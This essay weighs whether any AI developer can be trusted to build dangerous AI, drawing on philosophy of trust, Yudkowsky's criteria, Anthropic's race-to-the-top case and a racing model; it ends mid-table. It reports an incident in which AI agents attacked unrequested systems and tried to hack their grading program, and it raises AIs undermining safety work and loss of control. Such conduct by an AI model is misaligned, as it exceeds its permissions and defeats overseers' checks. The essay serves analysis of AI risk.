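# Can any developer be trusted to build dangerous AI safely?

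## What the question is, and what a trustworthy developer would need

A small number of companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Several of them also say it could threaten human survival. The dispute over whether anyone should rely on such a company to do this work safely is old by the field's standards, and it rests on two short arguments.

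One begins with inevitability. Somebody will build AGI whoever abstains, the people who get there first will settle how much care goes into it, and so the world is safer if careful people are among them. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post of 2023 that opposes what the companies are doing, still grants that a lab could reasonably prefer to get there before a less safety-minded rival. It lists other excuses of the same family: fear of a world with several competing AGIs, fear of China, and the need to experiment on large models in order to learn how to align larger ones. (To align an AI is to get it to pursue what its makers intend.)

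The other argument is about the developers themselves. The job requires good motives, rare skill and the freedom to stop, and no one should assume that a given group has them. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, complained in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017) that "there is no good guy group in AGI". In his view, a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join.

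Neither argument gets far until "careful", "dangerous" and "rely on" mean something definite.

### The developers and the danger

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an August 2026 survey in the Chinese trade press, lists four in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. By late November, the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had called the frontier a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth well over a trillion dollars.

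"Dangerous AI" covers several different hazards. Loss of control means an AI system acts against everyone's intentions and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The route to it that gets the most attention at the end of 2026 is recursive self-improvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as the point where AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Misuse means the AI does what its user wants and the user wants mass harm, with biological weapons as the standard example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has already seen and blocked possible attempts of this kind, in a public reply reprinted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Seizure of power means a small group, which could be the developer itself, uses AI to rule everyone else. The remedies conflict to some extent,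 because secrecy that keeps a model away from terrorists also hides a developer's own ambitions.

Developers usually answer this question with a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities call for which safeguards and when the developer would hold a model back. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can rewrite it, so the question becomes whether the company can be trusted to keep that promise.

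### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

*Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 paper by the moral philosopher Baier and the source of much of the modern discussion, distinguishes trust from reliance. In one of its examples, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, but people still have to eat, so they go on buying there. They now rely on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him watch his shelves, where before they also counted on a minimum of goodwill. As Baier puts it, "we can still rely where we no longer trust". She tells the two apart by how people react when things go wrong. People who trusted can feel betrayed. Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular habits to set their day, so if he had overslept they would have been disappointed, but with no right to feel let down.

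Reliance is acting on the expectation that someone will behave in a certain way, whatever their motive. Trust adds something to reliance, and philosophers disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* classes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so people can trust a swindler or fail to trust an honest stranger. The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which the evidence supports, from well-grounded trust, where the other party really is trustworthy. Someone who reads the evidence about a company correctly can therefore still trust a company that is untrustworthy.

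The dispute over the extra ingredient matters when the other party is a firm. For the political theorist Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, trust is "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you if you value our continuing relationship enough to make my interests part of your own. Much of commerce fits this description. But a developer with hundreds of millions of customers takes on their interests only as far as that keeps them paying, and people who never bought anything from it stand to lose just as much in a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection, using the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He has made enough of their interests his own to keep them, but few people would call him trustworthy. Hardin himself sees limits to his kind of trust. Nobody can have such relationships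 in vast numbers, and even good ones fail when the stakes are very large. He asks who you would sell your house to if no court would enforce the contract and payment were spread over twenty years.

Baier's own answer, goodwill, has trouble explaining trust in strangers, since people trust them without assuming any particular warmth. The philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead: to trust someone to do a thing is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will meet it, for whatever reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from a shipwreck. An enlisted sailor in the water trusted the rescue crew to ignore their duty to pick up the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The crew did their duty, and he felt betrayed. An AI developer similarly has commitments to its investors, and in a serious emergency the public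 would be trusting it to break them. A working definition that doesn't settle the dispute is that trust is reliance which also counts on the other party's goodwill or commitment.

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley suspects that it hardly matters whether an organisation has goodwill, and that reliability may be all we need from it. She argues that individuals have no general duty to be reliable, so we need the idea of trustworthiness to pick out the respects in which they owe us reliability. But the public can simply require institutions to be reliable in the respects that matter, and we can direct any resentment at the people who founded, ran or failed to oversee the organisation. She compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine, where we hold the designers and operators responsible and feel nothing towards the machine itself.

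Hawley's focus on reliability is useful here because we need frontier developers to avoid catastrophe, and good motives are worth nothing without that. However, Hawley is confident in this standard only for public institutions, and frontier developers are private companies. Their reliability is also hard to establish in advance. We learn that a clock is reliable by watching it over many mornings. Hawley allows that in the limiting case of a single task, reliability is just success, and building the first AI that outstrips its makers is close to a single task, with no past record to consult. So a judge has to rely on indirect evidence: what developers want, what they know how to do, and what they gain by cutting corners. Motives therefore matter as evidence, whatever one thinks of their moral worth.

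The second opening argument is also milder than it sounds. Philosophers on both sides of these debates mostly agree that distrust is more than the absence of trust, so it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. A person can therefore refuse to assume that a developer is good enough without accusing it of anything.

### Trusted to do what, and under what pressure

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the British parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticises opinion polls that measure trust in general. Asked whether they trust fishmongers, she says, sensible people reply "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She thinks it is foolish to aim simply for more trust, because people can trust the wrong person, as the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. The sensible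 aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, which requires asking whether a person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, apply the same test to corporations, and O'Neill adds there that many failures have exploited a gap in knowledge between the two sides. The gap between a frontier AI developer and the public is one of the widest.

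Baier treats trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B with valued thing C", in which B usually has some discretion in looking after C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody had entrusted her with the decor. A developer that people had relied on to keep a powerful system safe would make the same mistake on a larger scale if it used the system to reorganise society for everyone's benefit.

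"Can this developer be trusted?" is really several questions with quite different answers. Will it publish honest test results? Can it protect its models from theft? Will it notice when the evidence turns bad, and stop? Would it give up decisive power once it had it? A company could be excellent at publishing honest results and still be very unlikely to give up power, so a good publishing record is little evidence that it would.

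The philosophers' examples mostly leave out the pressure to break trust. The primary-school teacher, for instance, has no strong incentive to skip the alphabet. Hardin's house sale is an exception, and it shows why pressure matters, since a buyer who readily repays a small loan may walk away from a debt the size of a house. Similarly, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can keep a promise to delay a model by a month and lose little, but that promise is less reliable if a rival is only a week behind.

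The question must also specify how reliable B has to be, since reliability comes in degrees. An alarm clock can fail one morning in a hundred and still be decent, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe is terrible for an AI project, at least for anyone who has the option of not running it. The full question is whether A can rely on B to do X, when doing X requires a given sacrifice from B, with a chance of failure that A can accept.

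### Four conditions

A careful developer takes catastrophic risk seriously and spends effort on reducing it, whether or not that effort is enough. A good actor is a developer that people could justifiably rely on to build dangerous AI without catastrophe. The term names a standard and leaves open whether anybody meets it. To meet it, a developer would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. Motive: it wants the right outcome.
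2. Ability: it can bring that outcome about.
3. Freedom to stop: it can halt despite rivals, investors and governments.
4. Constancy: it stays that way through changes of leadership and fortune.

A trustworthy developer needs both the motive and the ability to bring about the right outcome. Every account of trust that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys likewise requires the trusted person to be willing and competent. "The right outcome" is deliberately minimal here. It includes avoiding catastrophe and avoiding private rule over everyone else, but people disagree about what else a good future contains. Ability includes technical knowledge, the organisation to use it, and a sense of where that knowledge runs out. O'Neill mentions friends who are very confident that they can do certain things but overestimate themselves. Such a developer could pass every test of sincerity and still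 lack the ability.

A trustworthy developer also needs freedom to stop and constancy, because others can overrule a company's willingness to stop, and that willingness can change over time. Parekh's figures give some idea of the scale of investor pressure. Anthropic has committed to buy $895 billion of computing power, with annual revenue running at $81 billion, and OpenAI has committed to $750 billion, with roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Each has promised to spend about eleven years of its current revenue. These contracts do not forbid a pause, and revenue is growing, but somebody would have to pay for the idle machines. A government might also forbid a model, or order a developer to continue because a foreign rival has not stopped.

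A trustworthy developer has to meet all four conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a developer a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, given that it meets the ones before it. The chance that it meets all four is then about 66 per cent, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that it fails at least one.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky wrote his document because an AI researcher had asked him what a good project would look like. He grades each of six qualities on a scale that runs from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and sometimes higher. The token level can be very low. For security, it requires only that random people can't wander through the building. The table shows the higher standard for adequacy, along with the condition from the list above that each quality mainly serves.

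| Dimension | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The whole chain of command, up to the final board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders keep a means of erasing the disks in case it tries to give the AI away. | Motive, constancy |
| Research closure | Everyone on the project agrees to keep discoveries inside it, and information goes only to those who need it. | Ability |
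| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort. Staff pass screening like that for a security clearance, and the AI runs on machines cut off from outside networks. | Ability |
| Common good commitment | The leaders are bound to something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, and meanwhile put first not destroying or wounding humanity themselves. | Motive |
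| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who has already devised deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority, and everyone expects the work to be terribly hard. | Ability |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of anyone else. | Freedom to stop |

Half of the list concerns things an ordinary reader might not connect with virtue. Yudkowsky wants so much secrecy because he expects a period of at least a year in which the first AGI is still too unsafe to use for protecting the world, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy everything. If he is right, one leak is enough, and a well-meaning project with poor security is as deadly as a malicious one. This is a forecast, and a reader who expects danger to build up gradually across many systems will want less secrecy and more outside inspection. In either scenario, a developer's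 ability includes preventing the theft or leak of what it has built.

Requiring a lead makes a developer's freedom to stop measurable, as the time it has before competitors catch up. A project that is two years ahead can use some of that time to work slowly. But to get that far ahead, it has to build faster than everyone else, so even a careful developer must race before it can slow down. Yudkowsky says little about investors. Among outside powers, he worries mostly about boards and heads of state, and he wants no project to answer directly to a Trump or a Putin.

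He dwells on command because the danger of seized power remains even if alignment succeeds. He thinks the first working AGI would have to stop all other projects from building something uncontrollable, which would give its operators a veto over nearly everything AI might later be used for. If their values are bad, or merely narrow, the loss could be permanent, so it matters whom the AI obeys as well as whether it obeys.

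Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset the real killer among these dimensions because it is hard to recognise from outside. People with ordinary caution cannot easily tell deep thinking about safety from confident talk about it, and they do not know what they are missing. A well-meaning founder who lacks this mindset therefore cannot reliably hire people who have it. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that an adequate project essentially had to go through trusting himself or his colleague Nate Soares, though he would not wholly rule out one led by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. This conclusion is harder to accept, because a standard that almost nobody meets except the man who wrote it invites suspicion. The standard could still be right, but it gives outsiders one more person to trust and no better way of checking.

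### Three constructed cases

Definitions tend to look fine until somebody tries them on an example, so here are some invented ones.

The first case is a company whose founders all fear catastrophe and whose safety team is the best in the field, but whose money will run out in eight months unless it releases a stronger model. Tests on that model are ambiguous. The founders would like to wait, but they release it. By the four conditions, this company is not a good actor because it lacks the freedom to stop. That may seem unfair to people who want the right thing and know how to do it. They could argue that if they had waited, a more careless rival would have taken their place, so a person of good motives would have released the model too. That may be true, and it may excuse the founders, but it doesn't make the model safer. The verdict is about what others can rely on, and nobody can rely on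 this company to stop. The founders could say so in advance. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks developers to state publicly which specific, verifiable observations would lead them to consider stopping. A reviewer who liked the post thought that a responsible developer should not pause alone, but should at least say what it would do in different circumstances. Outsiders would then know which pressures the company could withstand, and could try to remove the others.

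Suppose a firm's owners care only about money, but the firm operates under a strict law. Inspectors test every model, a regulator can block a release, and the fines would ruin the owners. The firm is like Baier's shop with the guards at the door. People may reasonably rely on it for whatever the law covers, but they would be foolish to trust it. If the law could specify every dangerous act and the inspectors could see every one of them, the definition of a trustworthy developer should include this firm, and the condition on motive would be unnecessary. In practice, the firm will know things about its models that no inspector has thought to ask about, so the definition needs that condition to cover what oversight can't. O'Neill distinguishes corporate cultures that only comply with the law from those whose members check and challenge each other beyond it, and the difference shows in situations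 the rules don't cover. The owners would also have every reason to lobby for a weaker law. For now, the strict law is hypothetical, at least at the federal level in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills before Congress in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models.

The last company has an admirable founder. She is honest, technically brilliant, and has twice turned down money so that she could delay a model. Her board can dismiss her by a simple majority. The company fails on constancy, because the public trusts her but its safety depends on an organisation that could replace her in an afternoon. Making her impossible to remove would be worse, since one person would then control a decisive technology and nobody could correct her if success, fear or flattery changed her. Yudkowsky's halfway measure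 is a contract that transfers control of the technology from the board to the researchers who understand alignment. This helps against a reckless board but not against reckless researchers. Constancy requires an arrangement that would still work under a less admirable leader, and that is hard to achieve through a company's articles of association.

### Better than its rivals, or good enough

Much of the public argument about Anthropic, the company that argues hardest for careful builders, relies on comparison. Amodei, answering a critic, said that the sacrifices his company had made for safety far outweighed the failings the critic listed. He also defended the strategy behind them, a "race to the top" in which a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards better practice. Even if he is right about the balance, Mowshowitz, who admires some of what Anthropic does and finds much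 of the rest deeply disappointing, points out in October 2026 that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Judging whether a developer is better than its rivals takes different evidence from judging whether it is good enough. The first requires comparing policies, spending, candour and conduct, and some developer will rank highest even if all of them are dreadful. The second requires knowing how hard the problem is, which comparisons between companies cannot show. Mowshowitz thinks that if safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, Anthropic has some operations to fix and the goal looks within reach. If the difficulties go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone, including the best company. Two observers could therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether it is good enough,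 because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in building AGI and its careless rival a 30 per cent risk. If one of them is certain to build it, anyone who can help the careful developer get there first should do so, since that cuts the risk by 20 percentage points. If there is a realistic way for neither to build it yet, the relevant comparison is between the 10 per cent risk and the risk of waiting, however much safer the careful developer is than its rival.

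That is why people making the two opening arguments can talk past each other for so long. "Let it be careful people" requires only that some developers be more careful than others, provided that somebody will build AGI regardless. "No such people can be assumed" is about whether any developer is careful enough, and a person can hold it while agreeing that some are more careful than others. The arguments conflict over whether AGI will be built regardless, and over how a careful developer's presence at the frontier affects how fast everyone else moves.

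## The case for having a careful developer at the frontier

People usually put the case for careful builders in one sentence, which hides how many separate claims it makes. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not a careful developer takes part.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends on choices its builders make.
3. A careful developer's own systems will be safer than the ones its rivals would build in its place.
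4. Some of the most useful safety research, and much of the influence over other companies and governments, is open only to a developer at or near the frontier.
5. The gains from premises 3 and 4 exceed the harm the developer does by speeding everyone up.

Anthropic has made this case for years. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on the most advanced models as a major reason the company exists. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) states the conclusion most boldly, claiming that if Anthropic operates as planned, the overall risk from AI is lower than if the company didn't exist.

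Two other defenders deserve a full hearing, though neither is independent. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he says he is "not exactly a neutral party". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. His defence is the more instructive because he concedes so much.

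The conclusion does not need every premise. A developer might do good through its influence even if its systems were no safer than anyone else's, or by winning the race even if it had no influence. But at least in Carlsmith's version, the argument does need the first premise, that someone else may build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) anyway. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the present risk of building it, and he sees no other viable justification.

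### Somebody will build it anyway

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that too many of the players in the AI race don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He is therefore baffled that many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. On that view, a company that joins the race is part of the problem. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic announced it was leaving, the players who don't want to slow down would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He also expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly for lack of their talent, but the result would be worse on balance.

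His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this may not always have been so. Around 2021 the field consisted mainly of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders were all anxious about AGI, and if one had slowed down, the others might have followed. Competitors without those worries came later. Karnofsky partly agrees, but thinks that even ten years earlier a withdrawal would have caused only a moderate delay. If Wiblin is right, people may have helped make "someone else will" true by acting on it. The premise could still be true today, but that history would be a reason for suspicion the next time somebody uses it to justify a new company or a national project.

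In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives the clearest treatment of the worry that the premise is self-fulfilling. He imagines two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country does, it is 60 per cent, and any survivors live under an order you like less. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. If the other country is rushing, you should too, since 50 per cent is better than 60 and you prefer your own order. But if the other country is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and hardly any prize is worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and who leave to chase hares once they expect the others to desert. Each country's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a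 country that announces that its rival will obviously defect may cause it to.

Carlsmith also gives the reply, which is that a player who thinks the dangers are imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does, and wouldn't want a general slowdown even if one were on offer. With such a player, the situation is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. So the first premise depends largely on how many capable developers are like that, and whether a government could stop them. Karnofsky would be very surprised to learn that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China secretly wish to slow down. He bases this on his impression of what people in the industry say in different settings, which is some evidence but hard for anyone else to check. On whether governments could stop them, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points to an odd double standard. People who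 respond to the enormous difficulty of alignment with enormous effort treat the difficulty of slowing down as a reason not to try, though it is far from obvious that slowing down is much harder than alignment.

The first premise also lacks a date. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, and said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later he repeated that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. These positions are consistent if powerful AI is coming in any case but its arrival date is not yet fixed. That is probably the most defensible reading of the first premise, but it makes the fifth harder to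 satisfy, because every month by which a careful developer brings that date forward counts against the developer.

### How much depends on the builder

Amodei thinks the risks of building AI depend on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He says that when he entered the field, some people talked as if the chance of disaster were fixed, which he thought was a mistake. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how it tests them. The risk of people losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

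How far this is true depends on how hard alignment is, and in 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should build it. A careful developer makes a large difference only in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic one, a careless rival would probably also avoid losing control of its system, and in the pessimistic one, building the system carefully would not make it safe. Anthropic said it was aiming its research at the intermediate scenario.

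Anthropic wrote that in the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods fail and then sound the alarm. That is a legitimate role for a careful developer, but it means refusing to build, and persuading others to refuse, rather than building well. The company also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a careful developer could not tell which world it was in from several years of well-behaved models. Carlsmith thinks no developer, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan. He describes the best available plan as either getting lucky or having AIs that fall short of superintelligence do the research in a hurry, while people struggle to check their work and some of the AIs may be undermining it.

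The third premise is that the careful developer's own systems are safer. It is easier to find evidence about companies than about their systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas, citing relatively strong transparency, governance and technical research and a comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it uses a broader set of tests. The grades cover what a company does and publishes. A high grade is some evidence that a company's models are safer, but it doesn't measure how those models would behave if they had a chance to escape control.

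Incidents are a closer measure of that. Amodei says he called for slower progress in September partly because of a case involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's may have been less severe because it was more careful or because it was lucky, and there are too few cases to tell which. But the fact that Anthropic had such incidents at all suggests that any gap between the most careful developer and the rest is one of degree.

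### What only the frontier offers

In 2023, Anthropic gave several reasons for a careful group to work on frontier models rather than study safety only on smaller or older ones. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only someone with large models can demonstrate it. *The Checklist*, an outline from inside the company of what success would take, describes staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for the present stage, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

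The case also rests on a careful developer's influence, which Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours a frontier company can exert in three ways. It can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for competitors to adopt. It can build a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that others have to compete on responsibility too. And it can tell the world what powerful models are doing, which helps even if no competitor changes anything. His favourite kind of example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder for users to talk a model out of its safeguards. The company had to work hard to get them to function at all, and then harder to make them cheap.

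All this takes staff and computing power that competitors can devote to winning. Karnofsky argues that this "safety tax" is partly offset because many of Anthropic's best people joined in order to do this work, and their talent gives the company some slack. He compares good safety research to early spending on solar power, which needed subsidy until it became competitive. He admits that fiercer competition could use up the slack. When Wiblin suggested that Anthropic might end up spending nearly everything on keeping pace, Karnofsky called it "a very strong possibility".

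A critic can accept all these reasons and still ask how near the frontier a safety-minded company has to be. Most of Anthropic's research reasons call for access to models that are large by current standards, and a company six months behind the leader has that. In 2023 a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* wrote that an employee had reportedly said the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the very front, to avoid intensifying the race. The commenter found this strategy plausible, but noted that Claude seemed better than any model then available to the public, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI by racing each other. By November 2026 Amodei was writing that Anthropic influences rivals more when it leads, though it still has some influence from behind. So the research argument supports being close to the frontier, and only the influence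 argument supports being first, which is also the position that most hurries the other companies.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this influence on rivals the race to the top. Amodei stresses that the term means showing that responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, so that something like market forces spreads it, and not rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. His best example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anyone can copy published safety methods, and published risk analyses improve public oversight.

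A careful developer can also influence regulation, though this is slower. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They wanted something that companies might adopt and that could later serve as a prototype for law. He thinks this has partly worked, since most of the regulation that has passed or looks likely to pass borrows heavily from the frameworks. Anthropic's own framework also led the company to give its security team more staff, after the team said it could not comply without them.

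Safety frameworks are the usual evidence for the race to the top, but companies' promises to governments may also explain them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and twelve eventually did so. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. Meta introduces its framework as being in line with the commitments it signed there, and METR lists IBM and Samsung as further companies that published similar documents in response to Seoul. When Meta's framework appeared, a forum post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted several more within a week, as companies tried to look as if they were keeping their Seoul promises before the next summit in Paris. That looks more like companies rushing to meet a deadline than competing for talent.

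The two explanations can both be true. Governments could ask for frameworks in 2024 partly because a few companies had shown in 2023 that a business could publish one and survive. The outsiders who helped invent the idea, the developers who adopted it first, and the governments that set a date then share the credit. How much a careful developer deserves depends on whether someone else would have gone first without it, which nobody can observe. The recruitment story has the same weakness, because Amodei sees rivals become interested after candidates speak up but can't see what those rivals would have done otherwise.

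Speed and quality are further problems. *Don't rely on a race to the top* observes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, which is slow for a race. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the first draft from Musk's company xAI as largely placeholders, with a fuller version arriving six months late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the best practice among developers scored 75 per cent on risk governance, against a median of 20, and 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17. Some commitments also seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. If careful companies do raise the standards of others, they had not yet raised the typical company's very far, and even the best practice fell well short of full marks.

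*Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely, and that distinction matters more than any of these figures. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, raising the minimum level of safety helps much more than raising the average. Karnofsky largely agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to reach really low risk without government policy, and he defends voluntary measures with an analogy from his years of funding animal welfare. Campaigners who asked companies for cage-free egg pledges got them surprisingly easily because the pledges cost the companies little, and he thinks perhaps half or more of the pledges have held.

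The same logic limits the race to the top. Rivals will copy a method that improves the product, or a policy document that takes a few months of staff time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread everywhere, and people still argue over whether it is a safety technique or a commercial one. Rivals are less likely to follow a company that holds back a profitable model for a year, because they gain by letting it do so alone. Amodei seems to accept this, since he asks for coordination across the industry on the rate of progress rather than expecting Anthropic's example to be enough. Some of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

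### What haste costs

The main drawback of the strategy is that it can speed up AI development. Amodei, its leading advocate, writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has navigated this tension imperfectly. A strong model forces competitors to hurry their own, and a demonstration that a method works saves others from trying the alternatives. Success also attracts investors, whose money buys computers. Anthropic's founders were speeding up the field even before the company existed. By Anthropic's account, members of the founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI.

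Defenders answer that time was worth less then. Karnofsky doesn't think people were doing very much with the years before 2020, which a delay would have extended. Amodei compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. This is a fair defence of early haste, because safety depends mostly on the interval between models worth studying and models too dangerous to build, and bringing both forward by a year leaves that interval the same length. But the defence is weaker for more recent haste, because if extra time became valuable in 2026, that is also when a leading company does the most harm by using it up.

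*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. A winner that chose safety of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

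Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the risk of disaster rises slightly in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so every team chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It is 67 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

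Information increases risk in this model, and risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the best team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Yudkowsky asked for a project two years ahead of the rest for the same reason. Extra competitors reduce risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

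The model's finding that going from two teams to three can increase the danger is awkward for someone thinking of founding a careful company. The founder can object that the model contains no careful developers, since all the teams have the same preferences, and this is a real limitation. But none of those teams is careless in the ordinary sense. Each regards a disaster as the worst possible outcome, and takes the risk anyway because of its rivals' positions in the race. In the version with no information, safety depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so a third team does no harm if its arrival lowers enmity from 1 to two-thirds. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A developer that says authoritarian states must on no account get there first is describing high enmity, though it may be right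 about those states.

### A break-even calculation

The five premises fit into one piece of arithmetic. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *s* of building the decisive system, and its system carries a risk *c*. (*s* now stands for a chance of winning, no longer for a level of safety.) If a rival builds the decisive system instead, the careful developer's influence has lowered that rival's risk by *r*. The extra haste adds *a* in either case. The risk with the developer in the race is then

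*s*(*c* + *a*) + (1 − *s*)(*q* − *r* + *a*)

and joining helps only if *s*(*q* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*r* is greater than *a*. The first term is the benefit of sometimes winning, and the second is the benefit of improving the others when it loses.

If *q* = 30 per cent, *c* = 15 per cent, *s* = 0.3, *r* = 2 percentage points and *a* = 3 points, risk falls from 30 per cent to 27.1 per cent. These values give the developer a respectable chance of winning and make the generous assumption that its systems are half as dangerous as its rivals' would have been without it. The table shows how the result changes when one value changes and the others stay the same.

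| Assumption | Risk if it joins | Change from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 27.1% | 2.9 points lower |
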